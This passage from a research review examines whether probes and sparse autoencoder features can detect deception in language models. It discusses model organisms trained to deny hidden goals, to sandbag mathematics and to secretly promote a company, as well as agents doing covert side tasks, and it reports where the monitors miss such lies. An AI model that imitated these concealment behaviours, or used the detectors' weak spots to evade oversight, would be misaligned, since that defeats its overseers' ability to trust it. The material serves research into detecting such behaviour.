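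Training on more varied data may help if there is enough variety. In *Did you lie?*, training on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies) from 0.84 to 0.81. But in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that combine information from several layers and tokens. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the one the user had requested. The strongest probes had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The instruction to carry out the secret task cannot explain the whole result, because many of the honest examples were earlier steps by the same agents, before they began that task.

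This success doesn't show that one signal marks every concealment strategy, because Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to detect only statements that a model believes to be false, which excludes misleading truths. They avoid part of this problem by adding a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, and supplying the answer "No". If the agent did a second task and didn't mention it, that answer is a false denial. If the same question works for other strategies, a monitor may not need a separate detector for each one, although someone still has to think of the right question.

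### From dense probes to sparse features

All these probes are dense, meaning that they can use every number in an activation, so their results do not carry over directly to individual SAE features. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds an activation x from features with strengths z_i and directions d_i, leaving an error e. A linear probe's score is then:

w·x + b = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·e + constant

The probe's score is in effect a weighted sum of feature strengths, plus whatever the SAE missed. If one feature is active only for omission, one only for deflection and one only for fabrication, each with a strength of 2 when active and a weight w·d_i of 1, the score rises by 2 for every strategy. The probe then transfers perfectly, but a heatmap would show each feature active for only one strategy, so the probe's transfer is not evidence of a general feature.

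Failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general feature either, as the invented heatmap showed. When a dense probe succeeds, the term w·e may contribute to its success, in which case no feature in that dictionary would account for the result.

Yoo and Skapars compared their principal components with the feature directions of a public SAE for the same model. The early components, which capture the most variance, matched individual features best. The ordinary probe relied mostly on these early components and transferred poorly. The components that did transfer were scattered throughout the list and included many late ones with weaker matches. This small piece of direct evidence suggests that the transferable information may be spread over several features or partly missing from the SAE's dictionary. It doesn't prove either, because principal components have to be perpendicular and can mix several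 concepts even when the SAE has a clean feature for each.

Researchers could test this with the 16 instruction pairs, since public SAEs exist for Gemma 2 9B. They could run the same unfinished statements through the model under each prompt, including those in the seven control pairs, and record how active each feature is. If evasion and forgery share a signal, some feature should be more active under both deceptive prompts than under their honest counterparts, and should not respond in the same way to the prompts about jokes.

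## From lies on instruction to spontaneous and trained concealment

Most of the probes described so far were trained on lies that a prompt asked for. A deployed monitor would have to catch concealment that nobody requested. A model might hide a product's faults because its instructions tell it to, because its job is to sell the product and mentioning the faults would hurt sales, or because its training rewarded glossing over faults. The customer might get the same reply in all three cases, but the network could produce it differently in each, so a feature that marks concealment in one case might not mark it in the others.

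Models sometimes conceal information without being told to. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks built from 159 scenarios based on US court cases. Each task gives the model an opportunity to mislead someone, such as by hiding an unfavourable regulatory investigation from clients, but does not tell the model to take it. Without added pressure, 3.0% of responses counted as fraudulent when the models advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message and 21.4% when they acted directly. The models concealed facts more often than they misstated them, but few deception benchmarks test for omission.

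### The same model, told and tempted

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, by the independent researcher Josiah Luikham, compares the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked a question about it. For example, a prompt might state that a used car has flood damage and then have a buyer ask about the car's history. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to omit the fact or to fabricate something. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model classified each reply as honest, an omission or a fabrication.

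The table shows how well linear probes at layer 35 distinguished deceptive replies from honest ones. Chance is 0.5 for both balanced accuracy and AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

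Luikham concludes that probes transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round, but most of the gap comes from the test sets, because instructed deception is easier to detect. A fairer comparison divides a transferred probe's accuracy above chance by that of a probe trained on the test setting itself. This gives 96% (0.480/0.500) for transfer to instructed deception and 91% (0.393/0.434) for transfer to spontaneous deception. The 91% is slightly too high because it comes from the token position that worked best for training.

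The transfer is still impressive, because the spontaneous prompts contain no instruction to deceive that a probe could detect. The probes trained on them probably didn't just detect scenarios that provoke deception either, because at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, a probe had an AUC of only 0.604. The probes may instead have detected when a reply doesn't match the fact in the prompt, which they could do without detecting an intention to deceive.

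Other linear probes have transferred less well. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, tested five and found that each significantly reversed its ranking of lies and honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Transfer also failed in one direction when Luikham used probes to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly labelled all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed replies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. Random guessing among the three labels would get 33% of each. A heatmap column filled with instructed omissions may therefore be a poor substitute for one filled with spontaneous omissions, even if a general deception probe works on both.

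### Detecting deception and controlling it

To find out whether the same directions also control deception, Luikham steered the model with the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations. The judge scored the new replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for omission. These are the average scores on the spontaneous prompts:

| | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
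|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6 | 1 | 85 | 4 | 46 |
| Omission | 50 | 17 | 76 | 14 | 88 |

Without steering, the model omitted far more than it fabricated, which fits Kolt's finding. Luikham reports that the instructed directions generally steered better, but on these prompts that is true only for fabrication. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect both when added and when subtracted. The spontaneous fabrication direction may be weaker because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction, which left few examples to compute it from.

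In the spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest (consistent with 28 and 25 replies out of 29). Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average, so many of these fabrications were fragile, but the instructed and spontaneous directions clearly did more than disturb the model.

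The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. Detection worked best on the reply tokens. On those tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. Two nearly perpendicular directions could therefore push the model the same way, although Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may have been more alike. A researcher who ranks features by how well they separate finished replies could miss the ones that lead the model to deceive.

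### What the model believes

Luikham could label the replies because each prompt stated the relevant fact. In general, calling a reply deceptive requires knowing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, examines why this is hard to establish. They treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behavior. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are its words.

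A misleading reply may be a reflex, produced without considering what the audience thinks. An opossum that plays dead fools predators this way, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar. A poker player who bluffs chooses the bet because of what the opponent will believe. To distinguish a bluff from a reflex, researchers have to change what the audience knows and see whether the behaviour changes. Bluffs and reflexes may have little in common inside a network, so a detector tested only on reflexes could fail on bluffs.

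The model may also treat the scenario as fiction. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Half of the datasets Natarajan and colleagues used to test their 16 kinds of deception came from MASK.

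A prompt can even change a model's belief. Gemini dropped its MASK roles almost every time a user told it to stop role-playing. But when a system prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen might therefore be a sincere mistake, although a simple comparison with Gemini's usual answer would label the claim a lie.

Labels based on the chain of thought avoid some of this uncertainty, because models sometimes write that they intend to deceive. However, deceptive responses are labelled honest whenever the model does not write down that intent, so a test set labelled this way cannot show whether a detector responds to deception in general or only to written plans to deceive.

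### Thirteen models with a checked secret

AISI's *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, narrows the question to lying, defined as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The researchers surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The developers of AuditBench, for example, had checked only that their models behaved as intended. When a detector fails on such a model, the detector may be poor or the model may not be lying. The researchers rate the evidence for Anthropic's original model with a hidden objective among the strongest, because that model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

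Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Even the ordinary version answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, it falsely claimed to have them between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven hidden behaviours between them. Four behaviours come from AuditBench, including inventing citations in answers about AI safety. On each base model, one organism secretly assumes that the user is a woman and another assumes that the user is a man. The last behaviour is underperforming on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages.

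For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the model's responses to that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then trained the model on these responses without the prompt. The trained models state their secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. For example, when a user asks one whether it thinks the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

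To verify the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. Because an organism trained on such reasoning might only be repeating it, they also set unfamiliar tasks in which the belief would matter indirectly. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires "allée" if the speaker is a woman and "allé" if the speaker is a man. On tasks like this, the organisms based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on Qwen 3.5 and 49% for an earlier organism trained to assume a male user. Rates below 100% are expected, because a model can often answer well without using the belief. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

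The researchers acknowledge that this kind of verification is circular. Proving that a model believes what it denies requires detecting the lie, so a test can only include lies that some method already detects. Here, that method was reading the chain of thought.

### Four detectors on trained lies

The researchers compared these trained lies with prompted ones. They had 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors they tested tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

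The first detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the chain of thought and the answer. The second was the instruction-pair probe. The third was a new "did you lie?" probe, which read the model's activation at its yes or no when it was asked whether it had lied in its last message. The fourth looked for a pattern in the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians for the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought.

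| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained organisms, but the balanced accuracies exaggerate how much information disappeared. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, which may not suit an organism answering questions about itself. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The instruction-pair probe reached only 0.52, so roughly half of its fall from 0.85 may be due to the threshold. It ranks the trained lies as well as the "did you lie?" probe does, although the latter has the higher balanced accuracy.

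These drops do not all come from training. The researchers also used system prompts to make an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B keep the same secret about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and an AUC of 0.68, and the unrelated questions did about as badly. These two detectors therefore have trouble with this kind of secret whether the model is trained or prompted to keep it. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, with an AUC of at least 0.90, so training is a plausible cause of its drop on the trained one. This control covers only one type of secret in one base model.

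The judge had the highest balanced accuracy on the trained organisms, 0.82. This is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the belief. The judge's results on prompted lies show that it depends on readable reasoning. It scored 0.95 or more on many reasoning models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, which do not reason at length before answering. Lies would presumably be just as hard for it to detect in a model that concealed its reasoning well.

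Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal, with at least 95% probability". They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several auditing tools.

### Training on falsehoods that the text reveals

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported much better results. They sort knowing falsehoods by what evidence would reveal them to an observer. A falsehood is contextual if the conversation shows that the model knows better, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model tells the user it passed. It is introspective if an observer cannot tell from the transcript alone, as when a model denies having a hidden goal.

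FIBS, their training set, consists of contextual falsehoods and contradictions of well-known facts, which are much easier to label. About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer. For example, the assistant might name either Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. "Yes" is honest after Canberra and a lie after Sydney, and "no" is the reverse. The data contain all four combinations, so a probe has to relate the reply to the earlier answer and can't succeed just by recognising the word "yes" or the earlier lie.

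On the agents with a secret second task, more training data helped throughout the range the researchers tried, from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. On another benchmark of this kind, the best probe had an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.976 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps. At that threshold, the strongest probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the covert steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

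The variety of training sources mattered less than the earlier results on transfer might suggest. With 39,000 training transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUC by at most 0.005. This may be because many of the sources share the same question-and-answer form. Probes worked better on larger subject models, and every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

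These agents had instructions to carry out the second task, so the results are weak evidence about concealment for other reasons. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (November 2026) uses synthetic but more realistic agent scenarios in several domains to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes as models scale. Such scenarios can specify what a model reads, but they can't establish what its training led it to believe. The introspective tests in the FIBS work are more informative about those beliefs.

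### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

One of these tests resembles the omitted-hint cases in Anthropic's study. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a supposed answer key pointing to a different option. The same prompt sometimes changed the model's answer and sometimes did not, which gave them matched pairs. They then removed the reasoning and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. They supplied the reply "Yes", which is a lie only if the key had changed the answer.

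The largest type of probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, caught 53% to 97% of these lies on all but the two smallest models. It wrongly flagged at most 7% of the honest replies. Probes that scored only the last token, one layer at a time, caught no more than 42%. Some of the relevant information may therefore be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case an SAE feature from one layer would capture only part of it.

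In a second test, six models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest, every type of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 for separating false answers from truthful ones. Nobody instructed the models to lie, so this is some of the best evidence of transfer to lies that come from a model's ordinary training. However, the researchers used only the answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which left out at least 81% of each model's answers. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as 2 of the 90 questions, so a probe might partly be detecting the subject of the question. Training may also have taught a model to believe some of the false answers, in which case they would not be lies.

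The third test used seven of AISI's hidden behaviours, all in organisms based on Qwen 3.6, and one new organism. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the new organism promotes Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. With a free-tier customer, it behaves like the original model. The same denial is therefore false with enterprise customers and apparently true with free-tier customers, although the prompts differ by only one line.

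At a threshold meant to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. This comparison is a strong control for wording and would also work for sparse features, since a feature for evasive phrases should be about equally active in both cases. The control is not perfect, because the free-tier denials still had an AUC of 0.745 when compared with honest denials of other goals, where 0.5 would be expected if the model were concealing nothing. Some trace of the goal may remain in the free-tier setting, or questions about Bird Labs may raise the scores on their own.

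### How far the two results disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their largest probe with AISI's "did you lie?" probe on the seven shared behaviours, reporting a median AUC of 0.94 for theirs and 0.75 for AISI's. Here, their probe read each denial with the chain of thought still in context, and they had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the secret. The probe could therefore detect the contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. They also tested it with the reasoning removed and a question about truthfulness added. The last column of the table averages those results in the same way.

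| Hidden behaviour | AISI probe | FIBS probe, reasoning kept | FIBS probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from AuditBench | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| User's gender (two) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Failing at mathematics | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Without the reasoning, the FIBS probe keeps its advantage on the AuditBench behaviours but loses it on the user's gender, and it does worse on mathematics. The AISI figures are approximate because they come from a chart and are averages over both base models. The two groups also used different questions and honest examples, so small gaps in the table mean little.

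Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Did you lie?* emphasises balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while the FIBS work emphasises AUC. At the 2% threshold, with the reasoning removed, the FIBS probe caught a median of 37% of the lies across the seven shared behaviours. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, close to the 0.65 of AISI's probe, even though the FIBS threshold had the advantage of being set on each organism's own honest answers. So better training data and larger probes improved the ranking of some trained lies, but a monitor limited to few false alarms would still miss most of them.

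It is also unclear how much of this success requires access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a baseline that asks the organism whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Its median AUC over all eight organisms was 0.91, the same as the probe's. AISI's detector based on unrelated questions also uses answer probabilities but reached only 0.62, so asking about the lie itself may explain the difference.

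Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe misses the mathematics organism's lies because the organism doesn't necessarily believe, when it tells them, that it has the hidden goal. A separate model trained to answer questions about activations also did worst on this organism. When the researchers included an earlier turn in which the organism had underperformed on a mathematics problem, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

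But these lies had passed a filter that kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret, with statements such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". By AISI's standard, such statements are evidence of belief. The added turn also exposes the probe to a wrong answer, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. Their explanation may be right, but researchers who treat a missed lie as a sign that the model was not lying can no longer use that lie to measure the detector's miss rate.

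Both groups tested explicit false statements, mostly denials. The answer-key test suggests that a follow-up question can turn an omission into a detectable lie, but the question mentioned the answer key. A monitor often wouldn't know what the model had left out, so it couldn't ask about it directly.

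## Tests that try to prove a feature's label wrong

A feature's label is a hypothesis about what makes the feature active. Collecting more of the texts that activate it most is a weak test, because the label came from texts like these. Writing new texts on which the label could prove wrong is more informative. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for features that seemed to mark reasoning, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They studied reasoning in general, so their results bear on concealment only by analogy, but researchers could adapt the tests with small changes.

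Ma and colleagues first used contrastive selection to choose, for each model and layer, the 100 features that were most active in written reasoning relative to ordinary web text. A feature that responds only to a word common in written reasoning, such as "wait", "so" or "let", would also score well in this comparison.

### Why sparsity favours a verbal cue

An SAE's sparsity penalty may make such features more likely. To show why, Ma and colleagues analyse an idealised dictionary whose feature directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other (an orthonormal dictionary). The SAE can then choose the strength z for each direction separately. If the activation has a component x along a direction, the SAE minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For a positive x, the best strength is:

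z = max(x − λ/2, 0)

The penalty therefore sets any component with magnitude below λ/2 to zero and moves every other component λ/2 closer to zero.

Suppose λ is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2, and a behaviour has a total strength of 1, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. The squares of the components add up to the square of the total, so each component is 0.1 (100 × 0.1² = 1). All of them fall below the threshold, so the SAE removes the whole behaviour. But it keeps a verbal cue with a strength of 0.5 along a single direction, reduced to 0.3, even though the cue has only a quarter of the behaviour's energy, or squared strength.

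In the full analysis, the behaviour's components vary at random from text to text. If their typical size is still 0.1, about five of the 100 will exceed the threshold on any given text, and about 1% of the behaviour's energy will survive, compared with 36% of the cue's. A different handful will survive each time, so no single feature will be active consistently. Ma and colleagues prove a general limit for a behaviour of total strength b spread over n directions:

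surviving energy ≤ 2b²φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In the example, u is 2 and the limit is 0.054. With 400 directions, u would be 4 and the limit would be below 0.0001. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest components have a similar bias.

The argument depends on the behaviour using different combinations of directions in different texts. If it always used the same combination of 100 directions, that combination would itself be a direction, and a trained SAE could learn a feature for it with a strength of 1, which would shrink to 0.8 but not disappear. The analysis also takes the dictionary as given, and real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so those directions cannot all be perpendicular. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is not a full account of how SAEs learn. It explains how a cue could displace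 a behaviour, but only experiments can establish how often this happens.

### Inserting trigger words

In the first experiment, the researchers listed the words and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly in reasoning text. They then inserted a few of them, typically three words, into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used whichever raised the feature's activation most.

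The version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML covers 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and selection method. It reports that the inserted words activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, although a few supplementary runs gave 43% and 96%.

These percentages include small effects. A feature counted if its standardised difference was at least 0.2, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.56. In one run on Gemma 2 2B, 43 of the 100 features passed, but 35 of them showed a small effect and one showed a large effect (0.8 or more). Effects were larger in Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, where 83 features passed and 37 showed a large effect.

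A more useful measure is how much of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text the inserted words reproduce. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation was 417 in ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 in reasoning text, so the words reproduced 94% of the difference. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the words reproduced only 36% of the difference in medians. A few features with very high activations dominate the averages, and for a more typical feature the trigger words are only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning that accompanies it.

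The choice of texts may also have favoured cues, because the researchers used only the first 64 tokens of each reasoning text, where a model often restates the problem and announces a plan. A feature that responds to a deduction made halfway through the text might never have become a candidate. The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected on mathematics problems were also among the top 100 for general questions. That is well above the roughly one expected by chance, but low if these features mark reasoning of every kind.

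### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each feature detects and write two kinds of text to test the guess. The first kind had the pattern but no reasoning, and a text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second kind had reasoning but not the pattern, and a text counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. In the later version, texts of the second kind were paraphrases of those that had activated the feature most. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

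One Gemma feature was active on a passage where a model worked out how many stickers Jane has left, which began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers." It was inactive on a paraphrase with the same subtraction in plain statements, but strongly active on a passage about someone who "first comprehensively organized the server racks". The feature therefore seems to respond to a first-person style of describing steps.

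The researchers tested 196 features this way in their first version, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Neither did any of 117 features from three additional models. Some of the false positives are debatable, though. One describes packing china, with the plates wrapped separately and the cups cushioned first. The researchers' definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning, which this passage arguably contains.

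The standard is also strict. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, up to 50 of each. A feature that stayed active on 90% of paraphrases would fail on about five of 50, which is more than enough false negatives to reject its label. The search needed at most two rounds for three-quarters of the features, so most were probably much less reliable than that. Running the same search on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how often the search rejects a good label.

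### Steering and a softer conclusion

Ma and colleagues also steered three features in Gemma 3 12B. In the first version of their paper, amplifying the features lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. These figures do not fit their description of the changes in benchmark scores as minimal. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so in at least the first case the steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a valid answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether these features contribute to reasoning.

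The paper's overall claim became more cautious between versions. The first version, from January 2026, reported that inserted words activated 59% to 94% of features in 20 configurations, and concluded that features selected by contrast "primarily capture linguistic correlates of reasoning". The later version concludes that sparse features "can favor" such correlates in the settings studied, and that the results don't rule out reasoning spread across many features. The tests examined features one at a time, so they support the later wording better.

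### Steering that improved reasoning

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning features. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten words that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, and scored each feature by how much of its activation fell near these words. The score also favoured features active near many of the words instead of just one. From the 200 top-scoring features, they picked by hand 46 that seemed to match one of these three kinds of reasoning.

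They amplified each of the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and chose ten for further tests. The table shows four of the ten, with scores as percentages. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
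| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

In their summary, Galichin and colleagues report a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning. These figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME while slightly shortening the reasoning, so longer reasoning cannot explain every improvement.

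The gains are small relative to the noise. The best AIME result is four more correct answers out of 30. The researchers also selected most of these features for their scores on MATH-500, which exaggerates the gains there. They didn't use AIME or GPQA to select features, but they compared every feature with the same unsteered run. If that run scored low by chance, every feature would look better than it is.

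A comparison of SAEs provides separate evidence that these features respond to more than particular words. Galichin and colleagues looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained on different combinations of model and text. They found 4% of the features with the original Llama and reasoning text, none with the reasoning model and ordinary text, and 51% or 60% with the reasoning model and reasoning text, depending on the order of training. If the features responded only to words such as "perhaps", more of them should have appeared when the original model processed those words. However, the researchers counted a feature as present only if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other SAE, so they could have missed features whose direction changed during training.

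### What each result supports

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a feature could detect the word "wait" and also make the model more likely to write it, leading the model to check its work. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" raised accuracy on competition mathematics. Galichin and colleagues' steering is evidence that some features can affect how a model reasons, and perhaps how well, but it doesn't establish that those features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues' tests are evidence that a feature can be active when a model isn't reasoning, though such a feature could still be useful for controlling the model.

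Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues for some tests, but they selected features differently and steered only Gemma, so they did not attempt a direct replication. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat control, meaning and computation as separate questions. To compare such claims, they recommend varying the verbal cues independently of the reasoning a task requires.

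In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from small models' runs with a chain of thought and swapped them into runs without one, which made the answer more likely. This intervention was gentler than that of Galichin and colleagues, who added twice a feature's maximum strength, because the swapped strengths had occurred in a real run.

### What carries over to concealment

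The sparsity argument applies to any behaviour that spreads over many directions and varies from case to case. Nobody has established whether concealment is like this. If it is, stock phrases would be the kind of stable cue that survives, and Hoffend's features 6725 and 53054, which respond to standard self-descriptions and compliments, could be examples.

The figure of 45% to 90% does not apply to studies of concealment. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with web text, which differs from it in topic, format and style. Studies of concealment often compare two responses to the same prompt, which should leave fewer irrelevant differences between the texts.

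Whether a sentence conceals something depends on the question and on what the model knows, whereas a paraphrase of a calculation still contains the calculation. Tests of a concealment feature therefore have to keep the question and the hidden fact in the context. Omission is especially hard to test by inserting typical words, because it may not have any.

### A protocol for a concealment feature

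Suppose a researcher has found a feature that is active when a model deflects questions about a hidden objective. The first test is to insert the feature's typical phrases into candid answers. For example, a confession could open by thanking the user for a thoughtful question. The result is easiest to interpret as a share of the original difference:

share = (inserted − candid) / (concealing − candid)

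Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.2 in candid answers, 1.0 in concealing ones and 0.8 in candid answers with the phrases added. The phrases alone then reproduce 75% of the difference between candid and concealing answers. Neutral phrases of the same length serve as a control.

The second test is to reword concealing answers so that they avoid these phrases but still hide the objective. Ideally the model writes the new versions itself, since a feature may respond differently when the model only reads a text. The researcher should report how often the feature stays active, because anyone who searches long enough can find a few failures for almost any feature.

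The third test checks whether the feature is also active when a model openly withholds information or writes fiction about secrecy. For example, the model might reply "I can't share another customer's address", or write a spy story at the user's request, where the lies in the story deceive nobody. If the feature is as active in these cases as in real concealment, it marks withholding or the subject of secrecy rather than concealment.

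Next, the researcher steers the feature at several strengths in both directions and counts confessions, refusals and incoherent answers separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place:

h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction, and z and z′ are its old and new strengths. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE had missed, and that alone could change the answer. Even without this problem, a changed answer may not show that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an intervention that changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route. Conversely, removing a feature the model uses may change nothing if another part of the network does the same job.

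Finally, the researcher repeats the tests on a concealment strategy that wasn't used to find the feature. If the feature passes the tests on deflection but fails them on omission, the label "deflection" may still be accurate, but "concealment" is too broad.

The table shows which of these steps the main studies of sparse features and concealment report.

| Test | Hoffend | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview |
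|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phrases in candid answers | No | No | No | No |
| Reworded concealment | No | No | No | No |
| Honest privacy and fiction | No | No | No | Fiction filtered out, not measured |
| Steering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen strategy | No | Partly, on a few trading transcripts | No | No |

Most of these studies used steering as their only test. Research on linear probes, such as von Klinski and colleagues' work, has done more to test for the effects of wording.

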